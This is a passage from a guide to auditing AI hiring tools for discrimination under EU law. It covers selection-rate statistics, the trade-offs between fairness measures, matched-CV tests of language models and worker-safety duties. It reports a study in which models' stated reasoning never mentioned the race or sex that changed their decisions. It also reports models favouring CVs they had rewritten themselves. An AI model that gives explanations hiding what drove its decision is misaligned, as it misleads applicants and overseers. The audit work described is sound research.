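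Suppose the provider had run a pilot with a tenth of the applicants, and the ranker had shortlisted 6 of 40 women and 12 of 60 men. The rates and the ratio are the same, but z is only about 0.64, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. A 95% confidence interval shows the difference between the two tests more clearly. It is a range of plausible values for the true ratio, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples.

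| Applicants | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.995 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.31 to 1.83 | 0.64 |

The pilot results are consistent with women having anywhere from less than a third to nearly twice the men's chance, so they are not evidence of equal treatment. If the true rates were 15% and 20%, a test would find a significant gap only about 9% of the time with 100 applicants and about half the time with 1,000. The provider would need about 1,900 applicants to find the gap four times out of five. Until it has that many, it should judge the system by the unfavourable end of the interval, as with the parsing fault.

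Very large samples cause the opposite problem by making even tiny gaps statistically significant. If the ranker shortlisted 18.0% of a million women and 18.2% of a million men, z would be about 3.7, although the ratio would be 0.99. Wachter and colleagues compare this with medicine, where a treatment can have a statistically significant effect that is too small to matter to a patient. They therefore prefer measures that show the size of a gap. Even so, 2,000 more women would be shortlisted in this example if they were selected at the men's rate.

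### When the gap disappears within each job

Suppose the 1,000 people had applied for two different jobs.

| Job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 300 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| B | 30 of 100 (30%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Both | 60 of 400 (15%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |

The rates are equal for job A, and women do slightly better for job B, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. The overall gap arises because three quarters of the women, but only a third of the men, applied for the job that was harder to get. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

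The best-known case comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but researchers found no department with a significant bias against women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

Wachter and colleagues propose a measure that takes account of such differences, called conditional demographic disparity. It makes the comparison only among people who share some legitimate attribute R, such as the job they applied for:

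D_R > A_R

In the example, women make up 60% of both the rejected and the shortlisted applicants for job A. For job B, they make up 19% of the rejected and 23% of the shortlisted. Wachter and colleagues summarise such results in an average that weights each job by its number of applicants. Both jobs have 500 applicants, so the averages are 39% of the rejected and 42% of the shortlisted, which slightly favours women. In published data from six Berkeley departments, women made up 46% of the rejected and 32% of the admitted applicants overall, but 40% and 42% when each department was weighted in the same way.

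They want this measure to become standard evidence in cases about automated discrimination. It fits the comparison the Court asked for in *Seymour-Smith*, and it would give claimants and companies a common set of figures to argue about. Judges would still decide which attributes are legitimate.

The choice of attribute is the weak point, because it can settle the legal question in advance. Grazioso and colleagues liken the choice to deciding whether a disadvantage is justified, and warn that an attribute that stands in for a protected ground can hide a disparity. For example, if the provider of the ranker that marks down two-year career gaps compares women only with men who have similar gaps, the figures do not show how the penalty affects women, although the employer still has to justify it.

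Even the job applied for can be a bad variable to control for. If the provider's own software had recommended job A to women and job B to men, comparing women and men within each job would conceal the harm. The provider should therefore find out why women and men applied for different jobs.

*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) notes that the condition is hard to apply to more than one attribute, because the groups shrink. If the provider divided the two jobs further by four levels of experience and three of education, it would have 24 groups with an average of 17 women in each. Averaging across jobs can also hide gaps, since a ranker that put women ten points behind for one job and ten points ahead for another might look neutral overall. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) warns that combining the separate disparities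 into one figure requires care.

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues applied the measure to three American data sets, using past convictions, education and university grades as the legitimate attributes. They described their choices as arbitrary because they had no access to legal or subject experts. Many providers will also lack this access. The safest course is to publish the overall rates next to the conditional ones and to explain each attribute, so that a court or authority that rejects an attribute still has the overall rates as evidence.

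### Errors among qualified and unqualified applicants

Selection rates don't measure whether the ranker chose qualified people. To measure that, the provider needs each applicant to be labelled as qualified or unqualified. Suppose assessors label 120 of the 400 women and 240 of the 600 men as qualified, and the shortlist includes 54 of the qualified women and 108 of the qualified men. The provider can now calculate three more measures.

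| Measure | Formula | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | qualified people shortlisted / all qualified people | 54/120 = 45% | 108/240 = 45% |
| False positive rate | unqualified people shortlisted / all unqualified people | 6/280 = 2.1% | 12/360 = 3.3% |
| Precision | qualified people shortlisted / everyone shortlisted | 54/60 = 90% | 108/120 = 90% |

Qualified women and men have the same chance of being shortlisted, and the same proportion of shortlisted women and men are qualified. But an unqualified man is about one and a half times as likely to be shortlisted as an unqualified woman.

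The provider cannot remove this difference without creating another one. The ranker shortlisted twice as many qualified men as qualified women. Because precision is the same, it also shortlisted twice as many unqualified men, 12 against 6. But there are only 1.3 times as many unqualified men as unqualified women in the pool, so their rate has to be higher. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links the measures. In it, p is the base rate, the share of a group that is qualified:

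False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

With equal precision and equal true positive rates, the only part that differs between the groups is p, which is 30% for women and 40% for men. The false positive rates must then differ too, unless the ranker never shortlists an unqualified person. Shortlisting three more unqualified women would raise the women's false positive rate to 3.2%, close to the men's, but lower their precision to 54/63, or 86%. Shortlisting 20% of women while keeping their precision at 90% would select 72 qualified women, giving women a true positive rate of 60% against the men's 45%.

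Chouldechova examined COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, the software had rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that people it rated as high-risk were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Both were right, because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A false positive harms a defendant but helps a job applicant. In recruitment, the harm comes from a low true positive rate, which means that the system rejects many suitable applicants.

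Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Suppose the ranker gives each applicant a probability of being qualified. The scores are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the women and 70% of the men with a score of 0.7 really are qualified. One might also want qualified women and men to have the same average score, y, and unqualified women and men to have the same average score, x. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so:

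0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3 for women, and 0.4y + 0.6x = 0.4 for men

Only y = 1 and x = 0 satisfy both equations, which means the ranker never makes a mistake. An imperfect system can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even if the conditions are met only approximately, the system must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal. The result also applies to human recruiters who score applicants.

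### Whether the "qualified" label can be trusted

The labels account for the entire gap in selection rates in the example. A group's selection rate equals its base rate (the share of the group labelled positive) multiplied by its true positive rate and divided by its precision. The true positive rate and precision are the same for both sexes, so the ratio of the selection rates, 0.75, equals the ratio of the base rates, 30% to 40%.

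If the labels came from past recruiters, label bias could hide a real gap. Suppose 160 women were qualified, but the recruiters overlooked 40 of them. A ranker that had learned from similar decisions might shortlist none of those 40. Measured against the recruiters' labels, the true positive rate for women would be 54/120, or 45%, the same as for men. Measured against actual qualifications, it would be 54/160, or 34%. The base rates would both be 40%, so they would no longer explain the gap.

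Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, use "bias preserving" for measures that take past outcomes as their standard, such as comparisons of true and false positive rates. They use "bias transforming" for measures that compare decision rates directly and so force people to decide which differences to accept. They recommend bias transforming measures because EU equality law is meant to reduce existing inequality as well as stop new discrimination. They also argue that a company relying on a bias preserving measure may have to justify the resulting disadvantage.

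Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) distinguish two problems in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*. Labels may be inaccurate, as when recruiters overlook good female candidates. They may also accurately reflect an existing inequality, as when fewer women hold a forklift licence because employers rarely trained them. Better labels would correct only the first problem.

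The base rates may also differ only because women and men apply for the jobs in different proportions. If 20% of each sex were qualified for job A, and 60% of the women and 50% of the men for job B, the number of qualified applicants could again be 120 women and 240 men. Women would then be at least as likely as men to be qualified for each job.

Equal selection rates are not sufficient, because a provider could achieve them by choosing women at random. If it replaced the women on the shortlist with 80 women chosen this way, it would select 20% of each sex, but only about 24 of the 120 qualified women. Their true positive rate would be 20%, less than half the men's. For a CV ranker, it makes sense to compare selection rates first, since they need no labels, and then check error rates using labels from independent assessors.

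### Which measure answers which legal question

| Measure | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Selection rates, their ratio and difference | Does the ranker put a group at a particular disadvantage? |
| Selection rates within a job | Does the gap remain among people who competed for the same places? |
| Selection rates among people who meet a requirement | How much of the gap comes from a requirement that the employer must justify? |
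| True positive rate | Does the ranker recognise suitable people equally well in each group? |
| False positive rate | Does it give unsuitable people in one group a chance that it denies to others? |
| Precision and calibration | Can a recruiter rely on a result equally for each group? |

The last three measures matter mainly for justification, because an employer will struggle to show that a ranker is an appropriate way to find good staff if it overlooks suitable women more often than suitable men. None of the measures shows whether an applicant's sex caused a low score, which is the main issue in direct discrimination. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists the lack of such causal knowledge as one of the obstacles to proving discrimination by AI.

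No metric value proves compliance, just as no fixed threshold does, and *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) recommends metrics only for identifying risks. Weerts and colleagues add that the same gap can mean different things depending on which group it affects. In *YS v NK*, a man challenged cuts to unusually large pensions, which mostly went to men. The Advocate General saw no particular disadvantage, since the cuts affected men more only because men still earned more and held more senior posts.

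A metric also does not show how a provider achieved equality. The ranker could reach a ratio of 1 by shortlisting 20 more women or 30 fewer men. Weerts and colleagues point out that some correction methods select fewer people from the favoured group, whereas the Court requires an employer to give the disadvantaged group the favoured group's advantages. If the number of places is fixed, the provider has to move some from men to women, so, as with reweighting, it needs evidence that the old scores underrated women.

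*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) tries to bring the statistics closer to that kind of reasoning. Its question is whether the difference that remains after accounting for legitimate attributes is real or comes from errors in the model's estimates. For the ranker, this means finding out whether women with the same relevant experience as men really do the job less well or just receive lower scores. This requires evidence from outside the ranker, such as the assessors' ratings.

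### Rankings and other results with more than two values

A ranker puts applicants in order, and the recruiter decides how far down the list to read. Suppose 400 women and 600 men apply, and women hold 60 of the first 180 places but only 2 of the first 20. If a recruiter reads only the first 20 CVs, the selection rate is 2/400 = 0.5% for women and 18/600 = 3% for men, a ratio of 0.17. A random order would put two or fewer women in the first 20 places only about once in 300 times. The provider should therefore compare groups at each cut-off that its customers commonly use.

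Some systems sort people into more than two categories. Suppose a tool selects 20% of women and 20% of men for interview, puts 30% of the women and 50% of the men on a reserve list, and rejects the rest. If the provider compares only "interview" with "everything else", it finds no gap, although the tool rejects 50% of the women and 30% of the men. Merging ethnic groups into "minority" and "majority" can hide differences in the same way. Grazioso and colleagues criticise reducing several outcomes to two, and have developed versions of the common measures for several outcomes and groups, along with free software to calculate them. Some of the usual measures cannot be extended in this way.

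Gaps can also build up across tools. If an employer uses three tools in a row, and each passes women at 90% of the men's rate, women get through all three at 73% of the men's rate. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) adds that suppliers may each optimise for a different metric, so that the combined system meets none of them. It recommends that suppliers disclose which definition of fairness they used. A provider whose ranker feeds another company's interview software should test the two together if it can.

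### Small groups and repeated tests

A ranker can look fair on each protected ground but treat a combined group badly, such as the older women in the earlier example. Grazioso and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering". The combined groups the provider has to compare soon become very small. Two sexes, three age bands, five ethnic groups and two disability categories make 60 combinations, so 1,000 applicants would average about 17 per group. Even if the ranker treated everyone alike and shortlisted 18% overall, about two of the 60 groups would by chance have nobody on the shortlist.

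Giving larger groups more weight reduces false alarms, but it gives the least weight to the smallest minorities, much as negative dominance does. A better approach is to collect more data on small groups, for instance by combining results from several employers and comparing people within the same type of job. The provider should count people rather than applications, because thirty applications from one person are not thirty independent results. If a group is still too small, the provider can read its members' CVs one by one and look for errors.

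Each additional comparison also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a provider makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and there are no real gaps, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each result must be significant at the 0.25% level. The gap between women and men in the example would then no longer be significant.

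Such a strict correction suits a researcher who wants to avoid reporting a false discovery, but it is less suitable for a provider looking for harm because it misses more real gaps. Wachter and colleagues suggest testing a group separately when there is already good reason to expect bias against it, and otherwise using a combined figure. A provider can also investigate every apparent gap and repeat the test on new applicants. A gap caused by chance will usually shrink or disappear in the repeat test, while one caused by the ranker will tend to persist.

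### Deciding what counts before the test

With so many measures, a provider can almost always find one that makes its system look fair, which Meding calls "fairness hacking". The provider in the example could advertise equal precision and equal true positive rates and leave out the ratio of 0.75. Article 9 requires providers to set metrics and thresholds before testing, but this limits fairness hacking only if they also fix the groups, the legitimate attributes, the cut-offs and the number of applicants in advance.

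For the ranker, the plan might require at least 1,900 applicants. It might also require the provider to compare women and men overall and within each type of job, both for the first 20 places and for the whole shortlist. The provider could commit to investigating any ratio below 0.9, and to collecting more data if the confidence interval extends below 0.8. The test on 1,000 people would then lead to an investigation, which would reveal the difference between the two jobs. The pilot on 100 people would also lead to an investigation because its ratio is also 0.75, even though its result is not significant.

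EU law sets no threshold, so the provider should record why it chose 0.9 and 0.8. If a later complaint concerns a group the plan left out, the provider should still test for a gap and record that it added the test afterwards.

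## Testing hiring systems with matched applications

A matched test can show whether an applicant's sex or ethnic origin caused a low score, which comparing groups cannot do. The tester copies an application, changes only a signal of a protected ground, such as the first name, and compares the scores, ranks or shortlisting decisions. If the CV ranker regularly shortlists Thomas Weber and rejects Sabine Weber with the same work history, the name must be the reason. The test is very close to the legal comparison for direct discrimination.

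Researchers first used the method on employers. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces it to a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered American job adverts with invented résumés. Résumés with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, as Gao, Jiang and Yan report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). The method is easier to use on software, because a provider can submit thousands of pairs without wasting recruiters' time. Since the applicants are invented, the provider usually needs no sensitive personal data and so does not have to rely on Article 4a.

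### Building the pairs

A first name is the simplest way to signal an applicant's group, but every name has its own associations, so the tester needs many names for each group. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used twelve pairs of Japanese first names whose endings clearly indicate sex, and gave every applicant the common surname Sato.

The effect of ethnic origin is harder to isolate because a name also suggests education, income and citizenship. If a German hiring system ranks Maximilian above Mehmet, the difference may be partly due to social class. The tester could add a matched application from Kevin, a name that many Germans associate with poorer families, to see how much of the difference might be due to class.

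Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, added titles, pronouns, memberships and languages to the names, as a real CV might. They also checked whether the models recognised these signals. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time. Finding no gap between groups is weak evidence of equal treatment if the model does not recognise the signal.

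Names do not indicate disability and only hint at age. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding disability-related awards to a résumé lowered its ranking by GPT-4. The comparison résumé in such a test needs an equivalent award unrelated to disability, because an award is also an achievement. For age, the tester can change the graduation year, but the older applicant then has either more experience or an unexplained gap. The tester can try both versions, and if the older applicant does worse in each, age is the most likely reason.

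The applications should vary in quality and include many near the cut-off for the shortlist, because a ranker that shortlists every excellent applicant may still treat borderline men and women differently. Including a version with no name also helps to reveal effects that a comparison of men with women would not. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models rated named applicants of both sexes below the nameless version and others rated them above it.

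### Order, repeated runs and the whole product

Language models often favour the applicant listed first. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the first applicant 63.5% of the time and the woman 56.9% of the time. If Rozado had always listed the man first, the models would have chosen the woman about 43% of the time, assuming the two effects add together, and their bias towards women would have looked like a bias towards men. Testers therefore have to swap or randomise the order of the applicants.

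Studies of other tasks have found similar effects. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models compared pairs of texts, and swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of the verdicts, depending on the model. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models favour early options more strongly as a list grows. A ranker that processes 200 applications at once in alphabetical order might therefore favour Ms Adler over Ms Yilmaz only because her name comes first. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ranking the same applicants several times in different random orders can reduce the problem considerably.

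A model may also give the same application different results on different runs. Suppose the decisions for Thomas and Sabine differ in 10% of pairs. If the decision also changes in 9% of cases when Thomas applies twice with the same application, most of the differences between Thomas and Sabine are noise.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) used this kind of baseline in *Bias in the Tails*. They had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, varying the applicants' names and running every version twice. They then simulated hiring decisions on a sample, using two of the four models to score the applicants.

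When Gemma and GPT-4o-mini read the full résumés, some groups consistently did better than others. These differences nearly vanished when the models read only the closing sentence of each summary, which assessed the applicant's fit. However, the share of comparisons in which changing the name altered the decision rose from 5.6% to 8.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.9% to 10.2% for Gemma.

Changing the name on an application moved some assessments up and others down, so a comparison of group averages would miss the effect. However, in 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name changed the assessment unusually strongly, a second run with the same name also changed it unusually strongly. A provider can therefore find many of these unstable assessments by running each application twice, and pass them to a recruiter.

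The tester should submit applications to the finished product, as an applicant or employer would. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical product that extracts the text of a CV, converts it into numbers, scores it and produces a shortlist. Pasting a CV into the language model alone skips most of these steps.

Hoffstedde and colleagues put a privacy filter in front of five models, and it replaced every name with a placeholder. GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests, apparently because the placeholder triggered the model's own safety filter. Only a test of the privacy filter and the model together could reveal this fault, which in a real product might have left those applicants without a score.

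### Analysing 1,000 pairs

Suppose the provider submits 1,000 pairs to the ranker, each with a man's and a woman's version of the same application.

| | Woman's version shortlisted | Woman's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version shortlisted | 150 | 60 |
| Man's version rejected | 40 | 750 |

The 900 pairs with the same result for both versions do not show which one the ranker prefers. McNemar's test uses only the other 100. If the name made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour the man or the woman. With b pairs favouring only the man and c favouring only the woman, the statistic is:

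χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 40)² / 100 = 4.0

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in about 4.6% of tests (p ≈ 0.046), so the result is barely significant at the usual 5% level. Gao and colleagues use a more cautious version of the formula, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. This gives 19²/100 = 3.61 and p ≈ 0.057, which is not significant. The provider should choose the formula before the test and should not dismiss a gap because p is slightly above 0.05.

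Gaps of very different sizes can produce the same test statistic. Here the statistic is 4.0, and the ranker shortlists 21% of the men's versions and 19% of the women's. That is a ratio of 0.90 and a gap of two percentage points (with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about four). If 10,000 women apply each year, a two-point gap means 200 fewer women on shortlists. A test of 100,000 pairs in which the ranker shortlisted only the man's version in 5,100 pairs and only the woman's in 4,900 would also give a statistic of 4.0, but the gap would be 0.2 points, or 20 women a year.

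Even a small gap in results is direct discrimination if the name really causes it, whichever sex benefits. Real groups of applicants may have different results for lawful reasons, but matched applicants have the same qualifications. The size of the gap shows how many people it affects and how urgently the provider has to act.

Matching also reduces the number of applications the test needs. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a two-point gap, the provider would need about 2,000 pairs like these, or 4,000 applications. With unmatched applicants, it would need about 12,500.

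These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but a thousand pairs made from ten CVs are not independent. Gao and colleagues used each job advert for four pairs. To allow for this, they drew 2,000 random samples of adverts, keeping each advert's four pairs together, and recalculated the gap for each sample. They used the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval.

### What audits of language models have found

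An influential early audit by Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which convert a CV and a job advert into numbers to measure how similar they are. The models favoured White-associated names in 85% of the tests and female-associated names in 11%. Many products now use language models that read and assess the CV themselves, and most audits of those models have found different patterns.

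Gao and colleagues asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of applications per model, with names typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often. The later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for a sex gap favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

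All 22 models Rozado tested chose women more often than men when they had to pick between two CVs. Stating each applicant's sex on the CV raised women's share of the selections from 56.9% to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated the labels between the sexes, the gap disappeared.

Hoffstedde and colleagues found a smaller preference for women in Japan. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format for jobs such as finance manager and nurse. The women's versions scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the difference was significant for four of the models. Telling the models to ignore names and sex had little effect, but removing the names almost eliminated the gap.

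Realistic details can bring out a bias that a simpler test misses. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first gave models résumés with short instructions, including a warning against bias, and found gaps of less than two points. They then added a real company's name and location and a description of its culture. With the same warnings, Mistral Small favoured Black applicants by 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured them by 6 to 9.

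Asking those three commercial models to explain their reasoning first removed the gap, but it returned when the instructions also told them to accept only the top 10% of applicants. The explanations never mentioned race or sex, even for the 63 résumés Karvonen and Marks examined closely, on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex. A provider therefore cannot rely on a model's stated reasons to detect discrimination.

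Their own remedy changes the model's internal calculations. They find a direction u in the model's internal numbers that separates, for example, men from women, and a neutral midpoint b along it. They then adjust each internal state v:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

This moves every applicant to the same midpoint along that direction and leaves the rest of v unchanged. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case. But it requires access to the model's internals, which a provider does not have if it rents a closed model from another company.

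### Why the direction of bias differs

Two other audits found an advantage for men. Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. The men's versions received estimates that were 1% to 2.8% higher on average in every combination of model and recruiter role. In *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), Sugat and Rochana Chaturvedi had mid-sized open-source models choose between equally qualified men and women for 332,044 Indian job adverts. The models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs, according to eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools 'Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles'* (2025).

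| Audit | Task | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Invite an applicant, yes or no | Men with the 2023 model; women or neither with later ones |
| Rozado | Choose between two CVs | Women |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Score one applicant | Women, slightly |
| Karvonen and Marks | Invite an applicant, with company details | Women |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Men |
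| *Who Gets the Callback?* | Choose a man or a woman for an advert | Men |

The results differ partly because the tests gave the models different tasks. GPT-4o-mini was among the models that preferred women in Rozado's test, but it estimated salaries $899 higher for men in the test by Keita and colleagues. A product that uses one model to shortlist applicants and suggest their pay could therefore disadvantage men at the first step and women at the second. The two effects do not cancel out legally, because they harm different people.

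Keita and colleagues signalled an applicant's sex through the name, title and pronouns, and also through descriptions. They described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic", as real references often do. When they used the same descriptions for both sexes in 300 of the résumés, the name, title and pronouns still raised the estimates for men in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where they could detect this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap between men and women, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

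When the models in Rozado's study rated the CVs one at a time, the advantage for women was negligible. But a forced choice between two similar applicants can turn a tiny preference into a decision, so a provider has to test its product using the same kind of comparison the product makes in use.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers trained newer models to avoid favouring White applicants and men, and at first overcorrected. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, and Rozado does not commit to a cause. Whatever the cause, a provider cannot assume that a new model has the same bias as the last one, or that its bias will harm the group that human recruiters usually disadvantage.

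### CVs written by AI

Many applicants now write their CVs with the same models that employers use to assess them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs that people had written before such tools were common and had several models rewrite them. The models then judged pairs of versions. After controlling for quality, Xu and colleagues found that most of the large models had a bias of 67% to 82% in favour of their own version over the human one. Preferences between different models' versions were less consistent.

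In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced this bias by 17% to 63%.

A hiring system that prefers AI-written CVs could put older applicants at a particular disadvantage if, for example, they use AI less often, even though writing one's own CV is not a protected ground. An employer would struggle to justify rewarding a writing style that has nothing to do with the job. A provider can test for this preference by having a model rewrite a sample of CVs without changing any facts, then comparing the scores of the original and rewritten versions.

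### Commercial products

Most published matched tests cover bare models rather than the products that employers buy. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied a real product, using 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the algorithm had an adverse impact on their group by US standards.

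These applicants were not matched, so the figures do not show that race caused the results. But the algorithms always give the same result for the same application, so the researchers could calculate what results people would have received for jobs they never applied for. The vendor of such a product could run a matched test just as easily, and would need to run each application only once.

The newest model in the audit by Gao and colleagues dates from April 2026, and many of the others are much older. A provider that uses a newer model has to run its own test.

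### What matched tests miss

A matched test can miss indirect discrimination. If both versions of an application contain a two-year career gap, a ranker that penalises gaps marks both down equally and the test shows no difference, although more women than men may have such gaps. To measure this penalty, the provider can vary the gap and keep the name the same. It then needs data on real applicants to find out which groups the penalty affects. It can check for parsing faults in the same way, by submitting one CV as both a text file and a scan.

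Removing names does not always prevent discrimination either. It worked well in Japan, where résumés followed a standard format and the name was the main sign of sex. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names on American résumés with college affiliations. Several models favoured applicants affiliated with historically Black colleges, so they had probably inferred race from the college. On a European CV, membership of a women's football team or a mosque's youth group could similarly reveal sex or religion.

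A good result applies only to the jobs, languages, signals and product version tested. A test that uses American names and job adverts is weak evidence of how the system treats a Turkish applicant for a warehouse job in Cologne. The provider needs CVs and adverts from the markets where it sells, and has to repeat the test when it changes the model, the model's instructions or the parser.

### The FINDHR tools

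FINDHR, an EU-funded project that ran from November 2022 to January 2026, produced free tools for this work. AlgorithmWatch's *Project "FINDHR"* (2022) lists a guide for software developers, a framework for auditing hiring systems, a protocol for monitoring them in use, training courses and a set of artificial CVs. CORDIS's *Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation*, the EU's summary of the project, names the job-advert company Adevinta among the partners, along with universities and anti-discrimination organisations.

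*Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo, 2025) describes 1,730 artificial CVs built from 1,211 real CVs that volunteers donated. The artificial CVs are useful for matched tests because they have no names or photographs, so testers can add their own demographic signals. But 69% of the donated CVs were in Spanish, and office and technical workers were overrepresented, so the set is less suitable for testing a system that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. A related data set, *Shortlisted CVs* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025), contains profiles designed to differ in both demographic signals and relevant skills.

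FINDHR's open-source software can adjust rankings to make them fairer and show which changes to an application would have improved its rank. It also measures differences between groups using secure multi-party computation, which lets organisations calculate a result together without showing each other their data. WIDE+'s *Just Hiring, a New Toolkit to Counter Discrimination in AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) presents this technique as a way to test for bias while protecting privacy.

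In a simple version, each applicant's answer to a question about disability is recorded as 1 for yes or 0 for no. The applicant's computer splits the answer into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 6,214 and −6,213 for a yes. It sends one number to the provider and the other to an equality organisation. Each side adds up its numbers for the shortlisted applicants. Adding the two totals gives the number of disabled people on the shortlist, but neither side learns any one person's answer.

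This could help providers meet the condition in Article 4a that no other party may receive the sensitive data. It is not settled whether these random-looking numbers count as sensitive data when the organisation holding them cannot read the answer.

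## Testing for harm to workers' health and safety

Software that manages employees can also injure them. A warehouse system may assign each picker the next item to fetch, set a target rate and record who falls behind. The AI Act requires the provider of such a system to assess risks to health and safety, but it defines neither term. Recital 5 includes both physical and psychological harm. The Court of Justice also took a broad view in 1996, when the UK challenged the Working Time Directive, referring to the World Health Organization's definition of health, which covers physical, mental and social well-being. A provider should therefore treat an anxiety disorder as harm to health, just like a broken wrist. Ordinary tiredness after a shift is not harm, but tiredness that lasts into the next shift is an early warning of it.

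A system can harm workers even when it works as its developers intended, for example by setting a pace that wears out pickers' shoulders. It can also harm them by malfunctioning, as when it misreads a sensor and sends a picker into the path of a forklift. The European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) covers both cases in its definition of risk and in its definition of a serious incident, which is an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, among other results.

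### What employers, machine makers and platforms already owe

Directive 89/391, the EU's general law on safety at work, requires employers to evaluate risks, combat them at source and adapt the work to the individual, in particular to reduce monotonous tasks and preset work rates. Employers must also consult workers about the effects of new technology. An employer can hardly evaluate the risks of a picking target without knowing how the software calculates it, so the employer's assessment depends partly on the provider's.

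Psychosocial risks are dangers to health from the way work is organised, such as excessive workload or too little autonomy. The directive covers them only indirectly, according to *Psychosocial risks at work* (EPRS, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. National rules range from detailed legislation in Belgium, Sweden and Finland to non-binding guidance in Ireland. In October 2026 the Parliament voted 413 to 210 to ask for EU rules (The Brussels Times, *MEPs urge EU executive to protect workers from psychosocial risks*, 2026). In *Parliament Has Spoken*, Williams Jimenez (2026) argues that employers should have to assess workload, working time, autonomy and how clearly they define each person's role.

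The European Commission may include such a duty in its planned Quality Jobs Act. The responsible commissioner hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December 2026. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) points out that existing laws leave gaps in the protection of ordinary employees. For example, software can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets.

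The Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Since the 2026 amendment, this regulation, rather than the AI Act, governs AI safety functions in machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives avoiding collisions and detecting people as examples. The amendment also obliges the Commission to add requirements that reflect those in the AI Act, including on risk management and incident reporting. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers still have to meet the regulation's general safety requirements.

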